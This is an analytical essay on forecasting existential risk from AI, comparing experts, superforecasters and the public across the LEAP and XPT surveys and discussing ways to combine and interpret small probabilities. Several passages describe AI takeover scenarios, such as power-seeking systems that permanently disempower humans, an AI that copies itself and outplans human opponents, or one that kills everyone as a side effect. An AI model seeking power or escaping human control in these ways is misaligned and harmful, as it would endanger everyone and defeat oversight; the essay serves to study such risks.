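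Nine months of rapid AI progress shifted the average forecast, but most people changed their answers only slightly. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

On some questions in the 2026 survey, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. Their median date for AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Both experts and superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a system that beats a professional in the top 10% at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming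 it happens, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

These dates compare the groups at one moment, so they don't show how much either group had changed its forecast. But the order is different from the XPT, where superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, though by a different definition. In LEAP's survey on AI research in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute still found that experts tended to predict more progress where the groups disagreed.

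Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress by more than the experts had. Their larger revision shows that they respond to evidence, but it also reflects their larger initial error. Both groups read the same test results and company announcements, so an error in interpreting these would affect both. Their new agreement should therefore not be counted as two independent confirmations of the same date.

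People can also agree about how fast AI will advance and still disagree about how dangerous it is. In the 2023 project, the worried participants put the chance that AI would outperform humans at most thinking by 2100 at 88%, and the skeptics put it at 90%, yet the two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100. A high level on Silver's scale can be good or bad. The superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact the most, and in the 2026 survey about 70% of them expected its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

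### Forecasts of harm

LEAP's next survey, open from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about harm directly, including whether by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Assuming such an event happens, superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to be a cyberattack or the result of AI errors in critical infrastructure.

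An event on this scale is very far from extinction, since killing even a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, some 16 million times the question's threshold. Expecting the smaller event can also be a reason to doubt the larger one. Some forecasters wrote that a serious accident would lead governments to impose protections before anything worse happened. Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Other forecasters doubted that warnings would be enough. How well society would respond to dangerous AI was also one of the main disagreements in the 2023 project.

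The survey also asked about an AI catastrophe, using the same 10% threshold as the XPT. Experts gave separate estimates for slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is at most a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the estimates made without a scenario.

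| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | No scenario | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute's summary gives these medians only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have moved toward the experts on catastrophe, as they have on impact. It does show that both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would raise the risk by giving governments and the rest of society less time to adapt. Rapid progress multiplies the experts' median risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than 12 for 2030.

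Speed may not explain the whole factor of five. A world in which progress turns out slow by 2030 may differ from the rapid world in other ways that could themselves lower the risk, for example because governments have already restricted AI or because the technology is harder to build than it looked. The table therefore doesn't directly show how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce the risk.

In September 2026 the Institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading AI models. At launch, the median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are more than twice the LEAP experts' medians. AI had probably matched superforecasters on short-run questions that July, so anyone who trusts a forecasting record above all else might prefer the models' higher numbers. But the models have no more experience of AI catastrophes than people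 have, and they were trained on human writing that includes both sides' arguments and published forecasts. Their estimates also varied, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

### Different experts and disputed scenarios

The LEAP experts' 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 falls between the XPT's 2022 medians of 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. Because the two studies recruited different people, the expert median could have fallen from 12% to 5% without any individual expert becoming less worried. The XPT's experts had unusually strong ties to effective altruism, while LEAP's panel includes many economists, policy specialists and computer scientists who don't work on safety. Finding out whether experts changed their minds would require repeated estimates from the same people, of the kind LEAP has for AI's impact.

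LEAP's scenarios have also caused problems. The panel's first survey asked participants to choose among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, with no option for anything below slow. One critic thought even the slow scenario was too ambitious. It had AI handling about half of freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes. A survey author replied that participants only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

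The survey also asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than asking directly how likely each scenario was. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the share a forecaster expects can differ from the chance they give the scenario. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel will recognize it, and a 60% chance that nobody will choose that scenario. The most likely share is then zero, even though the forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance. After readers objected, the Institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

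That mistake was about how likely each scenario is, so it doesn't alter the estimates of what would follow from one, but the vagueness of the scenarios does. A panelist who thinks AI has already gone beyond the slow scenario has to imagine progress stopping or reversing, while one who doesn't may imagine several more years of steady improvement. Both might give a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 while describing quite different worlds. The same problem appears more generally in LEAP's surveys, where forecasters with similar numbers often gave conflicting written reasons. For instance, they disagreed over whether heavy spending on data centers was a bubble or the start of a large rise in revenue.

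Converting any of these catastrophe figures into a probability of extinction requires an assumption about how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction. Applying the XPT's ratios of extinction to catastrophe, 25% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, to LEAP's 5% gives an extinction risk of roughly 1% by 2100. But those ratios come from different participants in 2022, and one of the main disagreements in the 2023 project was whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI.

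## Does novelty weaken both groups equally?

Because AI extinction has no precedent, generalist forecasters lack base rates for it and specialists lack feedback on their judgments about it. These problems can make both groups less accurate and still leave one more accurate than the other, so they justify trusting the groups equally only if both end up about equally inaccurate.

### Weighting forecasts by their errors

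When forecasters disagree, a standard method gives each one a weight based on the size of their errors. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace it to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. The method uses error variance, which is the average squared distance between someone's estimates and the truth. Suppose a forecaster has variance F and an expert has variance E. If their errors are independent and neither person is too high or too low on average, the forecaster's best weight is

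E/(F+E)

and the expert gets the rest. These weights make the variance of the combined estimate as small as possible. The table applies the formula to invented variances, purely as an illustration.

| | Forecaster's variance | Expert's variance | Forecaster's weight | Expert's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 0.25 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Novelty adds 4 to each | 4.25 | 5 | 54% | 46% |
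| Novelty adds 9 to the forecaster's and 4 to the expert's | 9.25 | 5 | 35% | 65% |
| Novelty adds 4 to the forecaster's and 9 to the expert's | 4.25 | 10 | 70% | 30% |

If the errors are in the natural logarithm of the odds, a variance of 0.25 means that the forecaster's odds are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, and a variance of 4.25 means a factor of about eight. The experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts for AI extinction in the XPT also differed by a factor of about eight.

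If novelty adds the same amount to both variances, the weights move toward 50%, but the forecaster still gets more weight because their variance is still smaller. In this example, the expert gets more weight only if novelty adds over 0.75 more to the forecaster's variance than to the expert's. So AI's novelty alone doesn't justify switching to the experts for someone who normally trusts superforecasters, unless they have reason to think it reduces superforecasters' accuracy more.

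Novelty could weaken either group more. Superforecasters probably relied on base rates more than experts did, so a lack of base rates would hurt them more. But much of their advantage comes from consistency, which doesn't require precedents, and an expert with a detailed theory may confidently apply it to systems it doesn't fit. The last row of the table covers that possibility.

The starting weight of 80% is also generous to the forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the XPT's first 38 resolved questions. If both start with a variance of 1, an equal loss leaves each with a weight of 50%. Adding 9 to the forecaster's variance and 4 to the expert's gives the expert 67%, close to the 65% in the table, because losses this large outweigh the difference in starting accuracy.

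Nobody can measure how much each group loses to novelty. Wang and colleagues report that a simple average of forecasts often beats one weighted by past errors, partly because the weights are hard to estimate well. There are no past errors to use for AI extinction, and the closest substitutes conflict. Experts were less surprised than superforecasters by AI's test scores and its Olympiad gold medal, but superforecasters predicted how novices would do in a laboratory more accurately than virologists did.

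### Errors that both groups share

The weights in the table assume that novelty gives each group its own separate error. It may instead give both groups the same error, for instance if they all read a report that exaggerates or understates the danger. Each estimate is then the truth plus the shared error plus an error of that person's own. If the forecaster gets weight w, the combined estimate is

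truth + shared error + w × forecaster's own error + (1 − w) × expert's own error

The shared error stays the same size whatever w is, because the weights add up to one. If the extra variance of 4 in the illustration is entirely shared, the separate variances are still 0.25 and 1, so the best weights remain 80% and 20%. But the combined estimate then has a variance of 4.2, compared with about 2.3 if the extra errors were independent and 0.2 on familiar questions.

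In that case, novelty would leave the forecaster's lead intact. But the forecaster alone would have a variance of 4.25 and the expert alone would have 5, so choosing one over the other would make little difference.

Correlated errors come from common sources of information or similar methods, according to *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024). Participants in the XPT shared many sources. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that many others had treated estimates of around 10% by the philosophers Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith as the pessimistic extreme and hadn't wanted to go higher. Another guessed that about an eighth of their group had reused Carlsmith's calculation with their own numbers. Outside the tournament, most members of Samotsvety Forecasting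 had read or at least skimmed the same Carlsmith report, which the team discussed section by section.

The experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% are both below 5%, so participants didn't simply copy the list. One reader of the results thought the experts had stayed close to it while superforecasters resisted it better. If so, much of the error would be the experts' alone, and giving them less weight would help. But we can't tell from the gap between the groups how large any shared error is. If everyone's estimate were three times too high, or three times too low, the experts' median would still be about eight times the superforecasters'.

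Shared sources also limit how much a large group can add to one person's judgment. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, considers N equally good experts whose forecasts have a correlation of ρ with one another. Together they are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, 80 experts are worth about two, and adding more would never raise this above two. At 0.2, the same 80 are worth fewer than five. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that such ceilings tend to be "remarkably low". Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of extinction, but it need not be high to make a panel of 80 much less informative than it looks.

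Agreement is also weaker evidence when people share sources. In Kahn's example, two slightly overconfident experts start from an assumption of 50% and give an event chances of 70% and 80%. If their information is independent, each has evidence the other lacks, so the combined forecast should be 88%, higher than either of theirs. If their forecasts have a correlation of 0.95, the combined forecast should be 76%.

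*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that any weight on a forecast applies to both its shared and its private information. A reader therefore can't use weights to count participants' original insights while ignoring what they took from common sources. To separate the two, the reader would have to study people's reasons as well as their forecasts.

### Who knows about each step

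Novelty may also weaken the groups differently at different points on the path to extinction. The table divides that path into four steps, which closely match the main disagreements that Rosenberg and colleagues identified in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

| Step | Who has relevant knowledge | How new it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches dangerous capability | AI researchers and people who track computing and investment | Partly new: past trends exist but may not continue |
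| AI acquires harmful aims, or someone misuses it | Alignment researchers for aims, security analysts for misuse | Harmful aims are very new, but misuse of technology is old |
| Safeguards and governments fail | Security engineers, regulators and political forecasters | Governments have handled many dangers, but none that could outthink them |
| Everyone dies | Epidemiologists, weapons specialists and climate scientists | Entirely new for humans |

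AI researchers have their clearest advantage on the first step, where they can check their forecasts every few months. Fewer of them have the right knowledge for the second step. Alignment researchers study whether training will produce harmful aims, but other AI specialists may know little about it. In one survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many were unfamiliar with specific AI safety concepts.

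Forecasting misuse requires different knowledge again. Intelligence services have studied groups that tried to kill on a large scale, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A generalist could calculate a base rate from such attempts, but would then have to judge how much more damage the attackers could have done with advanced AI. To do that, the generalist would need help from biologists or chemists, and also from people who know what the AI can do.

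In an online discussion of the XPT results, one reader argued that AI risk is partly a geopolitical question, which favors superforecasters. Extinction by a hostile AI would involve some form of war or struggle, and the forecaster has to estimate the chance that humanity loses. The reader wrote that someone who builds language models is an expert in software and has no special knowledge of how states manage threats or what future weapons could do.

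This argument is strongest for the period before any fighting. Superforecasters have answered many questions similar to whether governments will notice a warning, agree on rules and enforce them. XPT participants who trusted regulation also doubted that militaries would give AI sole control of nuclear weapons. Their opponents replied that people would hand important systems over to AI because it would run them so efficiently. People who study politics and business can contribute to that dispute without knowing how to train a model.

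The argument is weaker for the struggle itself, because a more capable adversary is also new. In past wars, both sides depended on people who needed food and sleep, and each could hope to frighten the other's leaders into stopping. An AI system that could copy itself and plan faster than its opponents might have none of these weaknesses. Skill at forecasting wars between states might therefore not carry over, and AI researchers have no experience of such a struggle either.

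The facts relevant to the last step come mostly from outside AI. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by a scientist at RAND, argues that extinction would be harder to cause than many people believe. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 survivors, around 160 times the XPT's threshold for extinction. One XPT team noted that two million people live in the Sahara. Another compared remote communities to raccoons, which pose too little threat for people to bother exterminating them.

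Other participants answered that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill everyone as a side effect of some other project. One suggested it could remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. A biologist can assess a known disease, and a chemist the energy needed to change the atmosphere, but neither can assess an invention nobody has described. Even the best-qualified specialists can therefore assess only part of this step.

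### One specialist and the superforecasters, step by step

Carlsmith's report allows a more direct comparison. He divided the route to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

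| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
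| Nearly all humans permanently lose power as a result | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three steps, which multiply to 42% against his 21%. They gave far lower ones for the last three, which multiply to 0.5% against his 25%. So in this exercise, their lower total came from doubts about how much damage AI would do and whether humans would lose control for good, not from doubts about the technology or how hard it is to align, where AI specialists could have taught them most.

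Carlsmith is only one specialist, and some of the superforecasters were also AI experts. Carlsmith regards the last step as largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record is little help. Specialists also disagreed with each other. Among the other reviewers of his report, who included philosophers and AI safety researchers, estimates ranged from 0.1% to at least 80% for the third step and from under 1% to 95% for the fifth.

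Combining Carlsmith's numbers for the first three steps with the superforecasters' for the last three gives about 0.1%. The opposite combination gives about 10%. Using estimates from the people who know most about each step is reasonable, but here the answer depends almost entirely on who is better qualified to judge the last three steps, and no group has a strong claim to be.

Researchers have begun to look for better questions about the steps in between. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to produce 75 forecasting questions for such a chain. That group is better suited to questions about AI than to questions about epidemics or war, so a similar project for the last steps would need a different mix of people.

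### Problems with multiplying the steps

Dividing an event into steps helps only if people can estimate each step while assuming that the earlier ones have happened. In 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made his overall chance less than 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%, and Trump won the nomination.

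Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver probably imagined the Trump of 2015 at every stage. A candidate who has already survived four stages is stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Likewise, if an AI system has already got past its developers' safeguards and done a trillion dollars of damage, it is probably more capable than average, or its opponents are less competent than people had hoped. A forecaster who pictures an ordinary chatbot at that point will underestimate what could happen next.

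People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the markets' 75% meant roughly an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Both figures might have sounded overconfident, but someone who refuses to give such high numbers can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages. Six guesses of 60% multiply to about 5%, whatever the subject. One XPT participant suspected that Carlsmith's calculation tended to produce answers near 5% because people tend toward middling probabilities at each step.

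A chain can also miss other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's six steps don't include a government or terrorist group deliberately using AI to cause mass deaths, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low an estimate of all existential risk from AI. But adding routes can make the estimate too high, because a forecaster who is reluctant to go below 5% for any route could make almost anything look likely by listing enough of them.

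The chance that a series of events all happen is always the product of their conditional probabilities, so the mistakes come from the numbers people put in. One check is to estimate the whole event directly and compare the two results, which Good Judgment had the superforecasters do in its survey. Their median estimate for all six steps together was 1%, but the product of their medians for the separate steps is only 0.2%. Some of that difference may come from using medians, since the median of people's products needn't equal the product of their medians. Even so, these two summaries of the same people's views differ by a factor of five, not much less than the factor of eight between the experts and superforecasters in the XPT.

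## If neither group is favored, what probability should one use?

The AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. A reader with no reason to trust one group over the other could combine the two estimates, replace them with a range or refuse to use them. Nobody can show whether the risk is high or low, so the lack of proof that it is high is not a reason to conclude that it is low.

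### Combining the two numbers

The simple average of 3% and 0.38% is 1.69%. The main alternative is to average the odds instead. A probability of p has odds of p/(1−p), so 3% becomes 0.03093 and 0.38% becomes 0.00381. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product:

√(0.03093 × 0.00381) ≈ 0.0109

This corresponds to a probability of about 1.07%.

A simple average makes sense if you think one group has the right probability but can't tell which. The geometric mean of their odds is more suitable if the groups have judged the same evidence differently. It also has the advantage that if both groups learn something that triples their odds, the combined odds triple too, which isn't generally true of a simple average.

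The choice makes little difference for the XPT medians. It matters much more when estimates are further apart, as in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where the two sides gave final estimates of 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe.

| Estimates combined | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% (XPT) | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 20% and 0.12% (2023 project) | 10.1% | 1.7% |
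| 3%, 0.38% and an imagined third group's 10% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Forecasters haven't settled on one method for combining probabilities. Four members of the Samotsvety team put the chance of a third world war at 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. Samotsvety (2024) published the geometric mean of these probabilities, 15%, rather than the simple average, 18%. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, treats the geometric mean of odds as the default for AI risk. After a commenter objected that the essay was too confident about this, Bates agreed there was also a reasonable argument for simple averages.

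A single answer of zero also makes a geometric mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT, found that 3% to 6% of the answers to four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that at least two-thirds of those zeros came from superforecasters. Leaving out the zeros, as the analysis did, is practical, but it removes the most confident skeptics and so raises the result.

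The last row of the table shows a problem with either average. Giving each group equal weight assumes that their errors are about the same size and that there are exactly two groups. If AI safety researchers counted as a third group with a median of 10%, the simple average would more than double without any new evidence about AI.

### Are equally ignorant people equally reliable?

Philosophers have long debated what people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone as likely as they are to be right. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill and work out their shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally good at this in the past, so Christensen thinks each should now be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own.

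Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) turns this into a general rule, the equal weight view. Before seeing either answer, a person should ask how likely they and the other person would each be to be right if they disagreed. If the chances are equal, the person shouldn't favor their own answer afterwards just because it is theirs.

Thomas Kelly objects, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), that this rule gives too little weight to the original evidence. If one friend added the bill correctly and the other made a mistake, the figures on the bill support the first friend's total, so the first friend has better reason to stick with it. On Kelly's view, a superforecaster who has judged the evidence on AI correctly needn't move halfway toward an expert who has misjudged it. But an onlooker who can't tell which of them made the mistake can't get a probability from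 Kelly's view and has to go back to the arguments.

The equal weight view doesn't automatically lead to the midpoint either. In the restaurant example, $44 is probably wrong, since it is correct only if both friends made a mistake. The friends should instead split their confidence between their two answers. Splitting confidence between probabilities of 3% and 0.38% does produce the simple average, but only if those two answers deserve nearly all of the confidence.

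Averaging the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities is doubtful for AI extinction, because the two groups may be equally reliable only in the sense that they are equally ignorant. If so, the average would be no better than either number. Averaging works for two running clocks that are each a few minutes off, because both readings depend on the actual time. Two stopped clocks showing three o'clock and nine o'clock are also equally reliable, since each is right twice a day, but nobody would average them and estimate the time as six o'clock.

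The comparison is too harsh on both groups, because they know about trends in computing, how governments have handled other dangers and how hard it is to kill people in remote places. No past result can show how much of the difference between 3% and 0.38% comes from this knowledge.

Another difficulty is that the two sides in the 2023 project may have had no reason to regard each other as peers. Elga argues this about people who disagree about abortion, because they usually disagree about many connected questions as well. Similarly, the two sides in the project also disagreed about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments, and each could reasonably see the other's views on those points as a sign of unreliability.

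A reader who suspects that both groups could be badly wrong may end up outside the range between them. Suppose the reader gives a 40% chance that the experts' figure is right, a 40% chance that the superforecasters' is, a 10% chance that the true risk is 30% and a 10% chance that it is practically zero. The overall probability is

0.4 × 3% + 0.4 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.1 × 0% = 4.35%

The doubt is split evenly between higher and lower probabilities, but the result is higher than either group's median because a small probability can rise much further than it can fall. Most of the result comes from the 30%, which needs its own justification, because without one the same arithmetic could make an alien invasion look likely.

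Doubt about both groups can also lower the estimate. A reader who gives an 80% chance that extinction from AI is practically impossible, and otherwise accepts the simple average of the two groups' forecasts, arrives at 0.34%, which is below the superforecasters' figure.

### How wording changes small probabilities

These calculations treat 3% and 0.38% as if people meant them precisely, but the XPT's survey of the public gives reason to doubt that. According to the Institute's full report, 912 college graduates answering in percentages gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause. When the Institute asked people from the same sample again, it showed them a list of known chances and had them fill in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. The public's median for extinction from AI also fell sharply in the follow-up.

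The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which one mattered, and readers of the report disagreed. One thought that people who consider something "extremely unlikely but not impossible" say 1% when thinking in percentages and one in a million when thinking in odds. Another suspected that the list of rare events made the difference, and proposed testing the two changes separately by giving some people rare examples as percentages and others everyday examples as odds.

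The second answer, 1 in 15 million for all causes together, is no more trustworthy than the first. It is certainly too low, because experts and superforecasters, who had a geological record to rely on, both put the risk of extinction from natural causes alone at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times higher. The first answer was probably too high, so the new format seems to have overcorrected.

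Experts and superforecasters would probably change their answers less than the public did, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of eight and left the superforecasters' unchanged, the gap between the groups would disappear.

*Probabilities might be off by one percentage point* proposes a rule of thumb that most real-world probabilities could be wrong by about one percentage point. An error of this size would matter little for an estimate of 40%. But the experts' 3% could be anywhere from 2% to 4%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% could be anywhere from zero to 1.38%, which is more than three times their estimate.

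### Belief and plausibility

If a single number is that fragile, it may be more honest to give a range. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes one way to construct it in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He argues that probability handles randomness well but ignorance badly. P(doom) is common shorthand for someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

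Suppose someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports rolling a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief, because only one face is known to have a star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen faces could also have stars. Someone who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, the share of seen faces with a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the unseen faces and would disappear if the person saw them.

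For AI, Lohn divides a forecaster's confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C/(C + N)

For the die, these parts are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The formulas show that the same probability can come from very different states of mind. In Lohn's example, an estimate of 25% could come from someone who claims to know everything relevant and sees a 25% chance, or from someone who is 99.6% ignorant and divides the remaining 0.4% one to three.

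Two groups could agree on the evidence for extinction and still report different probabilities. To illustrate this for the XPT, the table uses an invented Belief of 0.1% for both groups.

| | C | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.1% | 3.2% | 96.7% | 96.8% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 26.2% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 0.38% |

In this case, they would disagree only about how strong the evidence against extinction is. More research on how humanity might survive could then narrow the gap, while more research on how AI might turn hostile might not. But nobody asked the participants for these three parts, so the table shows only what their numbers could mean.

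The missing information matters even more when the groups are combined. Lohn gives an example of two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. Their combined probability depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or confidence that nothing will happen. It also depends on how the analyst treats contradictions. Dempster's rule discards them and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts them as ignorance. The last column applies the same calculations to the XPT medians.

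| What the remainder means | Rule | Lohn's example: Belief to Plausibility | XPT medians: Belief to Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% to 100% | 3.4% to 100% |
| Confidence that nothing will happen | Dempster's | 4.2% | 0.012% |
| Confidence that nothing will happen | Yager's | 3% to 32% | 0.011% to 3.4% |

The 0.012% from Dempster's rule is about 1 in 8,500, far below either group's estimate. The rule treats the two groups' estimates as independent evidence against extinction, so together they give a lower probability than either does alone. Independence is a poor assumption here because XPT participants read many of the same sources. For people who have studied the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives 1.07%, the same as the geometric mean of odds, when neither estimate gives any weight to ignorance.

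Lohn concedes that it is an important shortcoming that the rules give such different results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable." People have also had less practice estimating them than estimating probabilities. A high Plausibility is easy to misread. Anyone who knows almost nothing about a subject should give almost any claim about it a Plausibility near 100%, so a figure of 96.8% means that there is little evidence against extinction, not that extinction is probable.

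Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers wouldn't settle how much a government should spend, but policymakers could see whether a forecaster's 0.38% is based on evidence of safety or only on a lack of evidence of danger.

### Keeping the numbers out of policy

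In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments acting on extinction forecasts, though not to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They argue that when a government in a liberal democracy restricts what people may do, it owes them a justification they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard.

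Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an unprecedented event can sometimes have a well-founded probability. No asteroid has ended civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones from the relation between size and frequency. Physics and data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable record of smaller cases and no comparable physics, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard forecasts of extinction from it as guesses.

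On one view, a good track record doesn't help much, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. One forecaster might know the true probability of every event, while another is just as good but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better under a logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

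Those numbers are too high because forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out when comparing them. That lowers the requirement to roughly 100,000 questions under either score. The XPT had only 172, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for deciding when a government can limit people's freedom, but it doesn't help estimate the risk. They add that if any of the estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because research has found that domain experts forecast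 worse. In direct comparisons, however, generalists lead by much less than that suggests.

A good objection from a reader of the essay is that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would make it worse, as they say it probably would. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high.

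The other objection was that a forecast of extinction from AI includes a guess about how hard developers and governments will try to prevent it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, a forecaster who expected people to deflect it might put the chance of disaster near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission because of that forecast. Likewise, the superforecasters' 0.38% depends partly on their expectation that regulation will work, so a government that treated it as a reason not to regulate would remove part of the basis for the estimate.

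In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford doubts that P(doom) estimates even start a useful conversation. He compares them to a mainframe maker's careful forecast of world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still have failed the company, because it didn't cover whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

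Defenders of the numbers reply that people make decisions whether or not anyone writes down a probability. Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful to policymakers. Ezra Karger has defended the XPT by arguing that a reference set of numbers lets people see where they disagree. Someone who says the risk is "serious" may mean 1% or 50%. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her own estimate was only 15%. If she hadn't given a figure, people would not have seen that they disagreed with her about what counts as optimism.

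Many decisions also don't require an exact probability. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is, and a government considers the rule's downsides as bad as adding 0.01 percentage points to the risk. The rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1%, so experts and superforecasters would both support it. If the downsides are ten times worse, the threshold is 1%, and the groups would disagree. If they are a hundred times worse, the threshold is 10%, and both groups would reject the rule.

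| Cost, as an equivalent addition to the risk | Adopt if the risk is above | At 3% | At 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.1 points | 1% | Adopt | Reject |
| 1 point | 10% | Reject | Reject |

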